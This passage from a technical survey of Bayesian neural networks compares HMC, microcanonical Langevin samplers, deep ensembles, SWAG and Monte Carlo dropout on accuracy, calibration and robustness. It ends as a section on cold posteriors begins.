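HMC's 6.2-point advantage over SGD is a poor estimate of what it would add to a standard training recipe. SGD's accuracy of 83.44% is low for this task, largely because the training images were not augmented. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced ResNets in 2015, reported about 91% for a 20-layer version with augmentation and batch normalisation, so a single network trained in the standard way can beat HMC run without augmentation. A single network probably also overfits more without augmentation,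 which leaves more for averaging to correct. The comparison is still fair as a test of averaging, because all the methods in the table used the same images.

The priors for SGD and HMC also differed slightly. The weight decay selected by cross-validation for SGD corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, compared with 1/5 for HMC. This is unlikely to explain the gap, since HMC beat SGD at every prior variance tested.

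### Did the chains reach the posterior?

No test can prove that a chain has converged, because the chain may have missed a large part of the posterior. The usual diagnostic, R̂, compares the variance of samples pooled across chains with the variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if every chain covers the same range.

Izmailov and colleagues calculated R̂ for both predictions and weights. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. R̂ was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different parts of weight space.

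This matters less than it seems to, because different weights can compute the same function. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain. Each chain evidently passes through many networks with different predictions without jumping between isolated peaks of the posterior. Even so, separate chains chose different classes for about 6% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the reference isn't exact.

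### Small regression problems and film reviews

HMC's advantage extended beyond CIFAR-10. On five small regression data sets, Izmailov and colleagues used a network with 50 hidden units that predicted both the label and its noise level. Over 20 random splits of each data set, HMC had a better test log-likelihood than nearly all the alternatives, often by a wide margin. The alternatives included SGD, SGLD and a variational method. On Boston house prices, two other approximations had slightly lower squared error than HMC but much worse log-likelihoods.

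For IMDB film reviews, they used HMC to sample the posterior over the weights of a network with convolutional and recurrent layers. Three chains of 400 samples each gave higher accuracy and lower NLL than SGD, a deep ensemble, mean-field inference and SGLD. HMC also had the best accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-100. Its expected calibration error (ECE) there was only about as good as that of the other averaging methods, so better calibration by this measure doesn't explain its lead.

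They also tested whether the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The network was more confident about a random CIFAR-10 image than about a random photograph of a house number 88% of the time with HMC and 85% with the ensemble. A specialised detection method achieved 99%. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training data, HMC achieved about 86% and the ensemble about 85%.

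### Corrupted images

The results reversed when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five intensities. HMC's average accuracy fell to 70.91%, about the same as a single SGD network's 71.04%. Mean-field inference reached 75.40%, the deep ensemble 76.99% and SGLD 78.80%.

Poor sampling is unlikely to explain HMC's lower robustness, because some of the methods closest to HMC on ordinary images were also less robust. Cyclical SGHMC scored 76.43% and its preconditioned version 73.42%, compared with 78.20% for plain SGHMC. The weakness seems to come from the Bayesian model, and the methods that need less compute avoid some of it by approximating the posterior badly.

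Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found a cause that is easiest to see in MNIST. The corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them never affect the likelihood. If the prior treats such a weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The MAP estimate sets the weight to zero, but each posterior sample gives it a random value.

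These random weights have no effect unless a test image has non-black pixels in the corners. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 such weights with prior variance 0.1, and noise of standard deviation 0.5 reaches the corresponding pixels. The noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1.6 to the unit's input. If the input would otherwise have been zero, a ReLU unit's average output rises from 0 to 0.63. Averaging over more posterior samples doesn't remove this shift. In a linear model, the positive and negative contributions would cancel, so the average prediction would be unaffected.

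The argument extends to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. If

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = c₀

for every training example, the corresponding combination of a unit's incoming weights and bias keeps its prior distribution under an independent Gaussian prior. The MAP estimate sets that combination to zero. Convolutional filters slide over the whole image, so a single black pixel isn't a problem for them, but the same result holds for linear relations within the small patches that a filter sees.

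Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this by measuring the first-layer weights along the principal components of the data, directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. Where the inputs barely vary, the weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the prior's spread, and the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the test inputs along the 50 directions of least variation damaged the HMC predictions but hardly affected the MAP network. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two methods were similarly robust to noise.

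The theory also fits the pattern across corruptions. Noise breaks linear relations between pixels, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. HMC did badly on noise and was most competitive on rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. The failure also occurred without artificial corruption. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP network.

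Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because they average MAP solutions. Mean-field inference would still keep the prior over the weights attached to a pixel that is always black, but in the more general case its errors can reduce the problem. In the linear models of Odgers and colleagues, it gave too little variance in directions that the data left undetermined, which also makes it less sensitive to noise in those directions.

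The same mechanism can cause problems when data are scarce. If a training set has no more examples than input variables, some combinations of those variables must be constant across it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that Bayesian networks can do worse than MAP estimates on extremely small training sets, so Neal's good results on small data sets are not a general rule.

### A prior that follows the inputs

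To fix the problem, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov for the first-layer weights:

w ~ N(0, αS + εI)

Here S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. If the inputs don't vary in some direction, the weights have a variance of only ε in that direction. For convolutional layers, S is the covariance of the image patches. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

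EmpCov improved robustness, especially to noise, for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles in both cases. Laplace and Student-t priors didn't solve the problem, presumably because they too ignore relations between the inputs. The choice of prior matters a great deal here, although the priors in the earlier IMDB comparison made little difference on ordinary test data.

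EmpCov only partly fixes the problem. HMC with EmpCov did worse than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. For the convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov helped little until Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added another prior that constrains the sum of the weights. They tested EmpCov only on small networks with one chain each, because full HMC takes so much computation. EmpCov also changes only the first layer, but later layers can have a similar problem, for example when hidden units always output zero during training.

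### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

More recent samplers give up some of HMC's guarantees to reduce computation. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) first train several networks separately, as in a deep ensemble, then run a chain from each. Their method, MILE, therefore avoids using most of its computation to search for good weights.

The chains move at constant speed. If u is the direction of motion, with length 1, and d is the number of weights, the equations are

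dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [ ∇log p(w | D) dt / (d − 1) + κ dZ ]

where κ dZ is random noise. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any change along u, so the gradient and the noise can turn the chain but not speed it up or slow it down. The gradient keeps turning the chain towards regions of higher posterior density. With exact motion, the posterior is the long-run distribution for any noise strength κ.

A computer has to take finite steps, which again causes energy errors. MILE adjusts the step size to keep these errors near a target instead of using an accept-or-reject step. Each chain uses 50,000 steps for warm-up and tuning and 10,000 for sampling, with two gradient calculations per step, for a total of 120,000 gradients. A comparable ensemble based on the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses its own path lengths, needed about 1.1 million.

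Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues compared these methods on six regression data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table shows test NLL for three of them and the extra time that sampling took after the initial training. (In regression, the NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.)

| Data set | Deep ensemble | NUTS | MILE | NUTS time | MILE time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
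| Airfoil | −0.024 | −0.558 | −0.612 | 2.3 min | 0.8 min |
| Bike sharing | −0.390 | −0.625 | −0.645 | 48.3 min | 5.4 min |
| Protein | 1.024 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 152.9 min | 19.5 min |

MILE had the lowest NLL on all six. Training the initial networks for the bike-sharing data took 5.7 minutes, so sampling roughly doubled the total time. On the airfoil data, Sommer and Rügamer, who helped develop MILE, found that sampling was a better use of time than training a larger ensemble. The ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples, and it took longer to train.

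The classification results help separate the benefit of exploring around one solution from the benefit of combining several solutions. The table shows test NLL for two convolutional networks.

| Method | MNIST, 7,452 weights | Fashion-MNIST, 61,706 weights |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.299 | 0.361 |
| One chain | 0.209 | 0.225 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.179 | 0.227 |
| MILE, several chains | 0.129 | 0.216 |

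For the smaller network, separate training helps more than sampling around one solution, and using both is clearly best. For the larger one, a single chain does about as well as the whole ensemble. The benefit isn't universal, since MILE and the ensemble had the same NLL on IMDB reviews with one of the three attention-based networks.

### Using minibatch noise

MILE still needs gradients over the full data set. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) developed a minibatch version called SMILE. It adds no artificial noise, because the minibatches already turn the chain in random directions.

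This would be harmless in the limit of small steps if gradient noise were equally strong in every direction. They proved that unequal noise generally changes the long-run distribution. The preconditioned version, pSMILE, keeps a running estimate of the gradient noise for each weight and rescales the weights to make the noise more even. The correction is approximate because it ignores correlations in the noise between weights.

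To measure the remaining bias, they sampled from distributions whose exact properties are known. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with unequal gradient noise, the error in the estimated second moments was 0.245 without preconditioning and 0.038 with it (pSMILE). SGLD and SGHMC both had errors of about 0.185. pSMILE was therefore less biased than these older minibatch methods, but it was still far from exact, whereas the full-data sampler had an error of 0.0001.

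Large networks need a further safeguard. SMILE tracks the usual size of the energy errors, and if a step produces an unusually large one, it returns the weights to their previous position and resets the momentum. Without this rule, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The rule prevents the chain from diverging but, unlike HMC's accept-or-reject step, doesn't make the samples follow the exact posterior.

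Sommer, Diao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an 11-million-weight ResNet, and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a 22-million-weight vision transformer. They used eight chains for the ResNet and four for the transformer. The NLL is for the averaged prediction.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
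| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | 0.303 | 76.88% | 0.986 |
| SGHMC | 91.04% | 0.291 | 75.78% | 0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40% | 0.258 | 76.38% | 0.782 |
| pSMILE | 91.35% | 0.260 | 77.32% | 0.771 |

All three samplers have a lower NLL than the ensemble on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, pSMILE and cyclical SGLD are effectively tied, so most of the gain comes from sampling around trained solutions rather than from microcanonical motion. The single networks were only 85.4% accurate, while similar ResNets trained with augmentation reach about 95%. As in the HMC study, a weak baseline may exaggerate the benefit.

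Sommer, Diao and colleagues consider robustness to the initial step size a main advantage of pSMILE. The best evidence comes from a small language model with 10.8 million weights, for which they measured perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per character. With the best step size, SGHMC had a perplexity of 4.26 and pSMILE 4.30, compared with about 4.45 for the initial ensembles. With a step size ten times larger, SGHMC's perplexity rose to 10.9, while pSMILE's rose only to 4.45. On Imagenette, however, pSMILE was sensitive too. Reducing its step size from 0.15 to 0.10 raised its NLL from 0.771 to 0.893, which is worse than SGHMC's NLL at most of the step sizes they tried.

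Sampling took about 10% longer than the initial training for the ResNet and 2.6 times as long for the language model. That is a tiny fraction of the computation full HMC needs, but nobody has compared these large-network samples with a near-exact posterior. Chains that start at trained solutions may stay close to them, and weighting every chain equally doesn't account for how much posterior probability each chain's region contains. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale and defend the samplers by their predictive performance.

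Prediction is now the more computationally demanding part. The ResNet experiment kept 100 weight vectors from each of eight chains, so every test image must pass through 800 networks. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with recent sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when spread over ten processor cores. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after training, but consider how to do this well an open research problem.

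## Deep ensembles and dropout

The sampler of Sommer and colleagues begins by training several networks separately. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of such networks without the sampling stage. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than a deep ensemble because it gets many different predictions from one network by switching off random units. Neither method needs a formal posterior, so both help show how much of the benefit of Bayesian averaging comes from averaging alone.

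### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the standard recipe:

1. Choose a network that outputs a distribution over labels. For regression, it outputs a mean and a variance for each input.
2. Start M copies from different random weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy on all the data, in a different random order, to minimise the NLL.
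4. Average the copies' predicted probabilities with equal weights.

They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, a standard way to make ensemble members differ. This made performance worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the original examples.

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network, although the networks can be trained in parallel. On ImageNet, the first few additional networks helped most.

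| Networks | Classification error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared five-network ensembles with published results for Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression data sets. The ensemble often had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) but sometimes a larger root mean squared error. On the energy data, for example, the ensemble had an NLL of 1.38 and an error of 2.09, compared with 1.99 and 1.66 for dropout. The ensemble's networks predicted a separate noise level for each input, whereas the dropout networks used one noise level for the whole data set. Part of the difference in NLL may therefore come from the noise model rather than from the averaging.

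### Why different starts give different functions

Averaging helps only if the networks disagree, so Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. Networks trained from different initialisations had nearly orthogonal weight vectors. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because different weights can compute the same function, so Fort et al. also compared the networks' predictions.

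If two networks are each 90% accurate on ten classes and make independent errors, they disagree on about 19% of images. Separately trained networks disagreed less than they would if their errors were independent, but they still had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than networks drawn from around a single solution.

The next table shows how much five networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed about photographs of house numbers. The measure is based on the KL divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction.

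| Source of the five networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different stages of one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with five directions of variation | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

The two Gaussians describe how the weights moved late in training, so even though networks sampled from them make similar predictions, networks sampled from the exact posterior around one solution could disagree more. In HMC experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, a single long chain passed through many networks with different predictions.

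Fort and colleagues found that random starting weights contributed more to the differences between ensemble members than random data order did, though both contributed. The starting weights matter because training settles into a region of weight space quite early. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that runs which share training up to some early point, then continue with different data orders, end at solutions joined by a straight line of low loss.

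### Are the members posterior samples?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method, deep ensembles, non-Bayesian. They argued that a Bayesian average assumes one setting of the weights is correct and tries to identify it, whereas an ensemble combines models into a more powerful one.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) disagreed in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They pointed out that a deep ensemble retrains the same model several times, so with enough data its members should settle on one solution, as the posterior does. In the earlier coin example, every member would converge to the setting that best fits the 55 heads, and the ensemble would be just as wrong as the posterior predictive.

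In "Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization" (2020), Wilson and Izmailov mainly argue that prediction requires an accurate estimate of the integral over the posterior, and that sampling from the posterior is only one way to get it. A second network from the same basin, the region around one low-loss solution, often computes nearly the same function as the first and so adds little to the estimate. A network from another basin can add much more.

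On a small regression problem, with 200 HMC chains as the reference, an ensemble of 50 networks had about the right uncertainty between clusters of data, while mean-field inference was far too confident there. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but drawing more samples from the mean-field posterior made almost no difference.

The opposing argument is that training doesn't select solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, note that ensemble members differ only because of their random starts, minibatch noise and the number of local optima within reach. Suppose one basin has 90% of the posterior and gives class 1 a probability of 0.8, and another has 10% and gives it 0.3. The posterior predictive probability of class 1 is 0.75, but a large ensemble converges to 0.55 if random starts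 reach both basins equally often.

Each ensemble member also sits at a local peak of the posterior density, where posterior samples rarely fall. Sommer and colleagues therefore advise against collecting samples directly from the trained networks.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found a further difference between deep ensembles and exact Bayesian inference. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty is then the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. On unfamiliar images the variance was higher, as expected, but the members were also less certain individually. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same whether the images were familiar or not. In an example with exact Bayesian inference,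 unfamiliar inputs still had higher variance after a similar adjustment. Abe and colleagues conclude that the members aren't true posterior samples, but they take no side on whether ensembling counts as Bayesian averaging.

Wilson and Izmailov don't claim that the members of a deep ensemble are posterior samples. Much of the dispute is therefore about what "Bayesian" should mean. The factual question is how closely an ensemble's predictions match those of HMC. In the HMC study on CIFAR-10, the predictions of a 50-network ensemble differed from HMC's somewhat more than those of separate HMC chains differed from each other.

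### An ensemble that samples exactly

In linear regression the posterior has a single peak, so every member of an ordinary ensemble converges to the same weights and the ensemble represents no uncertainty about them. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a modification that makes each member an exact posterior sample.

For each member, draw a weight vector v from the prior and add fresh noise of variance τ² to every label, giving noisy labels ỹ. Then minimise

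Σ (ỹₙ − w·xₙ)² + (τ²/σ²) ‖w − v‖²

The penalty pulls each member towards its own prior draw instead of towards zero. With A = XᵀX + (τ²/σ²) I, the solution is

w = A⁻¹ ( Xᵀỹ + (τ²/σ²) v )

Its average over the random draws is the posterior mean, because the label noise and v both average to zero. The label noise contributes τ²XᵀX to the covariance of the bracket, and the prior draw contributes (τ⁴/σ²) I. These add up to τ²A, so the covariance of w is

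A⁻¹ (τ²A) A⁻¹ = τ²A⁻¹

which is the posterior covariance.

In the earlier example with one weight, unit variances and three labels averaging 2, each member's weight is (the sum of its noisy labels + v)/4, where v is its prior draw. Across members, the weight has mean 6/4 = 1.5 and variance (3 + 1)/16 = 0.25, which exactly match the posterior. If the members differed only in their prior draws, with no noise added to the labels, the variance would be 1/16, or about 0.06.

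The result doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks. *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles* (2018) argues that noisy labels create conflicts between weights in nonlinear models, and proposes putting all the randomness into the prior draw. In the example, this means drawing v with variance 4 instead of 1, which again gives 4/16 = 0.25. But the right variance depends on the likelihood's covariance, which has no simple formula for a network.

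Osband and colleagues preferred to add a fixed, untrained random network to each member and train the member so that the sum of the two fits the noisy labels. Members then tend to agree near the data and differ elsewhere. The method is also exact for linear regression. In their experiments on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it worked better than pulling the weights towards prior draws.

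### Repulsive ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin keep the members apart by making them interact during training. If ρ is the density of the members in weight space, the ideal update is

w ← w + ε [ ∇log p(w | D) − ∇log ρ(w) ]

The first term moves a member towards higher posterior density, and the second moves it away from places where members are already crowded. The two cancel everywhere when ρ equals the posterior. Since ρ is unknown, they estimate it by putting a smooth bump, or kernel, around each member:

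k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp( −‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² / h )

With infinitely many members and a suitable kernel width h, the ensemble converges to the posterior, but a small ensemble can remain far from it. For example, if two members are fitted to a single weight with a standard Gaussian posterior, both end at zero without repulsion. With repulsion and h = 1, they settle at about 0.52 and −0.52, which gives a variance of 0.27 instead of 1. No kernel width raises the variance above 0.28.

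Repulsion between weights can also fail to make the members' predictions differ, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. A second version therefore bases the repulsion on the members' outputs for a batch of training inputs. In a regression problem with two clusters of data, this version came close to HMC, while ordinary ensembles and those with repulsion between weights gave too little uncertainty between the clusters. Wilson and Izmailov had found ordinary ensembles adequate in a similar test, so the result seems to depend on the details of the network and its training.

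The differences were small on image data. The last column shows the probability that a network trained on CIFAR-10 is less certain about a random image of a house number than about a random CIFAR-10 image.

| Ensemble | Fashion-MNIST NLL | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | Detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.129 | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 |
| Repulsion between weights | 0.128 | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.838 |
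| Repulsion between functions | 0.125 | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.791 |

The version that best matched HMC on the small problem performed worst of the three on CIFAR-10. Researchers have since also tried repulsion between features or input gradients, as *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes.

### SWAG

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD visits around one solution. According to *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), SWAG continues running SGD after ordinary training has converged, with a high constant or cyclical learning rate, and saves the weights at intervals. The mean and covariance of the saved weights define the Gaussian, and SWAG averages the predictions of networks drawn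 from it. To save memory, the covariance has only a few directions of correlated variation plus a separate variance for each weight.

SWAG needs little more than an ordinary training run, but the width of its Gaussian depends on the learning rate and batch size, which aren't part of the Bayesian model. The Gaussian is therefore only loosely an approximation to the posterior.

Wilson and Izmailov combined SWAG with ensembling in MultiSWAG, which fits one Gaussian to each of several separately trained solutions and weights the Gaussians equally. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, drawing 20 networks from each Gaussian. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a much lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs.

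MultiSWAG averages 20 times as many networks as a deep ensemble at prediction time, so another experiment used only the mean of each Gaussian. This version also beat the deep ensemble on blurred images, with no extra computation for prediction. At least part of the improvement therefore comes from finding a better solution in each basin, rather than from averaging over the basin.

### Monte Carlo dropout

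Dropout keeps each unit on with probability p during training, and all units are normally on during prediction. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on at this stage too, running the network many times and averaging the outputs. They justified this as variational inference.

Switching off unit i has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. If mᵢ is the vector of those weights, dropout uses mᵢ with probability p and a vector of zeros otherwise, independently for each unit. This defines a distribution q over the network's weights, which we can use in the ELBO. A training pass with dropout gives an unbiased estimate of the expected log-likelihood under q.

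The KL term needs an approximation, because a distribution on isolated points has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior. Gal and Ghahramani replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian of fixed width. For a prior variance of σ²,

KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ Σ p‖mᵢ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The constant depends on p and the fixed width, but not on mᵢ. The remaining term is weight decay, so training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises an ELBO.

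The most serious objection is that the uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues proved that if the dropout rate and the penalty on the mean loss stay fixed, duplicating the data set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged.

Even in a model with one weight, the standard deviation of dropout's predictions can stay the same as data are added. Suppose the labels at x = 1 average 2, dropout keeps the weight with probability p = 0.9, and there is no weight decay. Minimising the squared error sets the weight to m = 2, so the output is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6 for any number of examples. With unit prior and noise variances, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.5 with three examples to 0.0006 with three million.

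A large network can reduce the spread by sharing its computation among many units. Some methods also learn the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that this improves the approximation with enough data, but note that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. Monte Carlo dropout remained very confident about some of the letters. A deep ensemble's uncertainty about the letters grew much faster as it averaged more networks.

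### Independent comparisons

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues published an influential comparison that included test data unlike the training data, such as increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Deep ensembles did best and variational inference did worst. Many researchers took this as evidence against Bayesian methods, but Wilson and Izmailov replied that the Bayesian methods in the comparison each covered only one basin.

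A competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 tested the approximations more directly by requiring entrants to match the predictions of long HMC runs, not just the true labels. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports that all the winners used ensemble-based methods, some of them ensembles of Bayesian networks. The entries were highly tuned for the competition's tasks, so their ranking may not hold elsewhere.

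Seligmann and colleagues compared variational methods, last-layer Laplace approximations, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on six data sets with realistic differences between the training and test data. The tasks included estimating poverty from satellite images and classifying wildlife photographs, online comments and product reviews. They started from pretrained networks for five of the six data sets.

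Combining several separately trained copies of a single-basin method generally improved both accuracy and calibration significantly, but ensembles did not bring the usual improvement in fine-tuning large language models. One likely reason is that all the members start from the same pretrained weights, which removes the main source of their differences.

They also measured how closely each method's predictions matched HMC's on CIFAR-10. Modern single-basin methods came closer than deep ensembles, and ensembles of those methods came closer still. Describing one basin well can therefore matter at least as much as covering several.

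Cheng and colleagues' 2026 comparison on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave a similar ranking. Repulsive ensembles and related methods were consistently strong, often matching or beating a single SGD network. The mean-field methods were weakest, even at their best temperatures. The study had no ordinary deep ensemble, so it can't show whether the repulsion helped. Cheng and colleagues also chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may have disadvantaged some methods on NLL and calibration.

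### Ensembles and larger single networks

A five-network ensemble has five times as many weights as one member, so comparing the two doesn't show whether a difference in performance comes from averaging or from size. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider ResNet. They used the Brier score, which is the summed squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so lower is better. Both models scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way.

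The two models also improved on mostly the same images. The correlation between their gains over a single ResNet-18 was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set. These correlations were about as high as those between two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

They then tested whether ensembles cope unusually well with changes in the data. Across 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, performance on the original test set largely predicted performance on altered or newly collected images. Ensembles, including those that mixed architectures, followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, NLL and Brier score. An ensemble does better than its members on unfamiliar data, but apparently no better than a single network that is equally good on familiar data.

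This comparison matched the models on performance, so it doesn't show which is better for the same amount of computation. Abe and colleagues cite studies in which a large network does about as well as an ensemble with a similar number of weights, but Dan Kondratyuk and colleagues argued in 2020 that ensembles of smaller networks can be more efficient. Ensembling is also more predictable, since training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

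Deep ensembles often outperform mean-field inference, even though only mean-field inference fits an explicit approximation to the posterior. A formal posterior therefore can't explain most of the gains in these benchmarks. A better explanation is that averaging helps when the networks are individually accurate and make different errors, though a larger network can provide some of the same gain. These results are weaker evidence about exact Bayesian inference, which none of the benchmarked methods performs. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, HMC was about one percentage point more accurate than the 50-network ensemble.

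## Why cooled posteriors often predict better

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to sample the posterior as Bayes' rule defines it. Many practical methods instead sharpen that distribution, putting more probability on the weights that fit best, which often improves their predictions. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect. It shouldn't occur on average if the prior and likelihood are correct and the averaging is exact, because the posterior predictive then has the lowest possible expected log loss. A consistent effect therefore means that the model is wrong or the approximation is inaccurate.

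### Cold and tempered posteriors

A cold posterior raises the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, for a temperature T below 1:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood:

p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

With T = 1, the cold and tempered posteriors both equal the ordinary posterior. With T = 0.1, both raise each example's likelihood to the tenth power, as if the network had seen that example ten times. The cold posterior also raises the prior to the tenth power, which divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. Aitchison (2020) notes in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that, for Gaussian priors, the two versions therefore differ only in the prior's width. For example, a cold posterior with T = 0.1 and prior variance 1 is the same as a tempered one with T = 0.1 and prior variance 0.1.

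The earlier regression with one weight, unit variances and three labels averaging 2 shows the difference.

| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1.50 | 0.250 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.025 |
| Tempered, T = 0.1 | 1.94 | 0.032 |

Cooling keeps the posterior's peak in place, so the cold posterior concentrates on the MAP estimate as T approaches zero. Tempering moves the peak towards the best fit to the data, which here is 2.

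In Langevin sampling, cooling multiplies the added noise by √T and changes nothing else. In variational inference, tempering means giving the KL term less weight. The divergence from q to the tempered posterior is

KL( q ‖ p(w) ) − (1/T) E_q[ log p(D | w) ] + constant

Multiplying by T doesn't change which q is best, and gives the negative ELBO with a weight of T on the KL term:

T · KL( q ‖ p(w) ) − E_q[ log p(D | w) ]

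Temperature should matter less as data accumulate. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, cites a proof that tempering doesn't affect predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. With enough labels, the posterior at T = 1 is already so narrow that cooling hardly sharpens it, but the posteriors of large networks are much wider than that.

Sharpening was common before anyone studied it systematically. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists variational papers with KL weights from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and four sampling papers with temperatures of 1/5 or less. In two of the sampling papers, the low temperature came from a coding error. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a deep Bayesian network performed well at T = 1.

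### A posterior that lost to ordinary training

They tested the effect on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (random flips and crops) and on a CNN-LSTM (a network with convolutional and recurrent layers) trained on IMDB film reviews. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1.

They sampled with a minibatch method that used momentum, cyclical step sizes and a separate scale for each layer. On CIFAR-10 they ran it for 1,500 epochs and kept one network at the end of each 50-epoch cycle, 27 in all.

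At T = 1, the averaged prediction on CIFAR-10 was 88.2% accurate, compared with 92.2% for a single SGD network. Accuracy and NLL were much better at temperatures below 0.1. The improvement persisted down to T = 0.0001, where the average also beat the SGD network. On IMDB, accuracy at T = 1 was 82.0%, again worse than SGD, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved calibration on both data sets.

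The comparison with SGD isn't quite fair to the Bayesian average. On CIFAR-10 the SGD network had a weight penalty of 0.002, which corresponds to a prior variance of about 0.005, while the Bayesian network's prior variance was 1. On IMDB the SGD network had the same prior as the Bayesian network, but it overfitted, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test result from any epoch. Neither problem affects the comparison between temperatures, because the runs at different temperatures all used the same prior and data.

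### Checking the sampler and the prior

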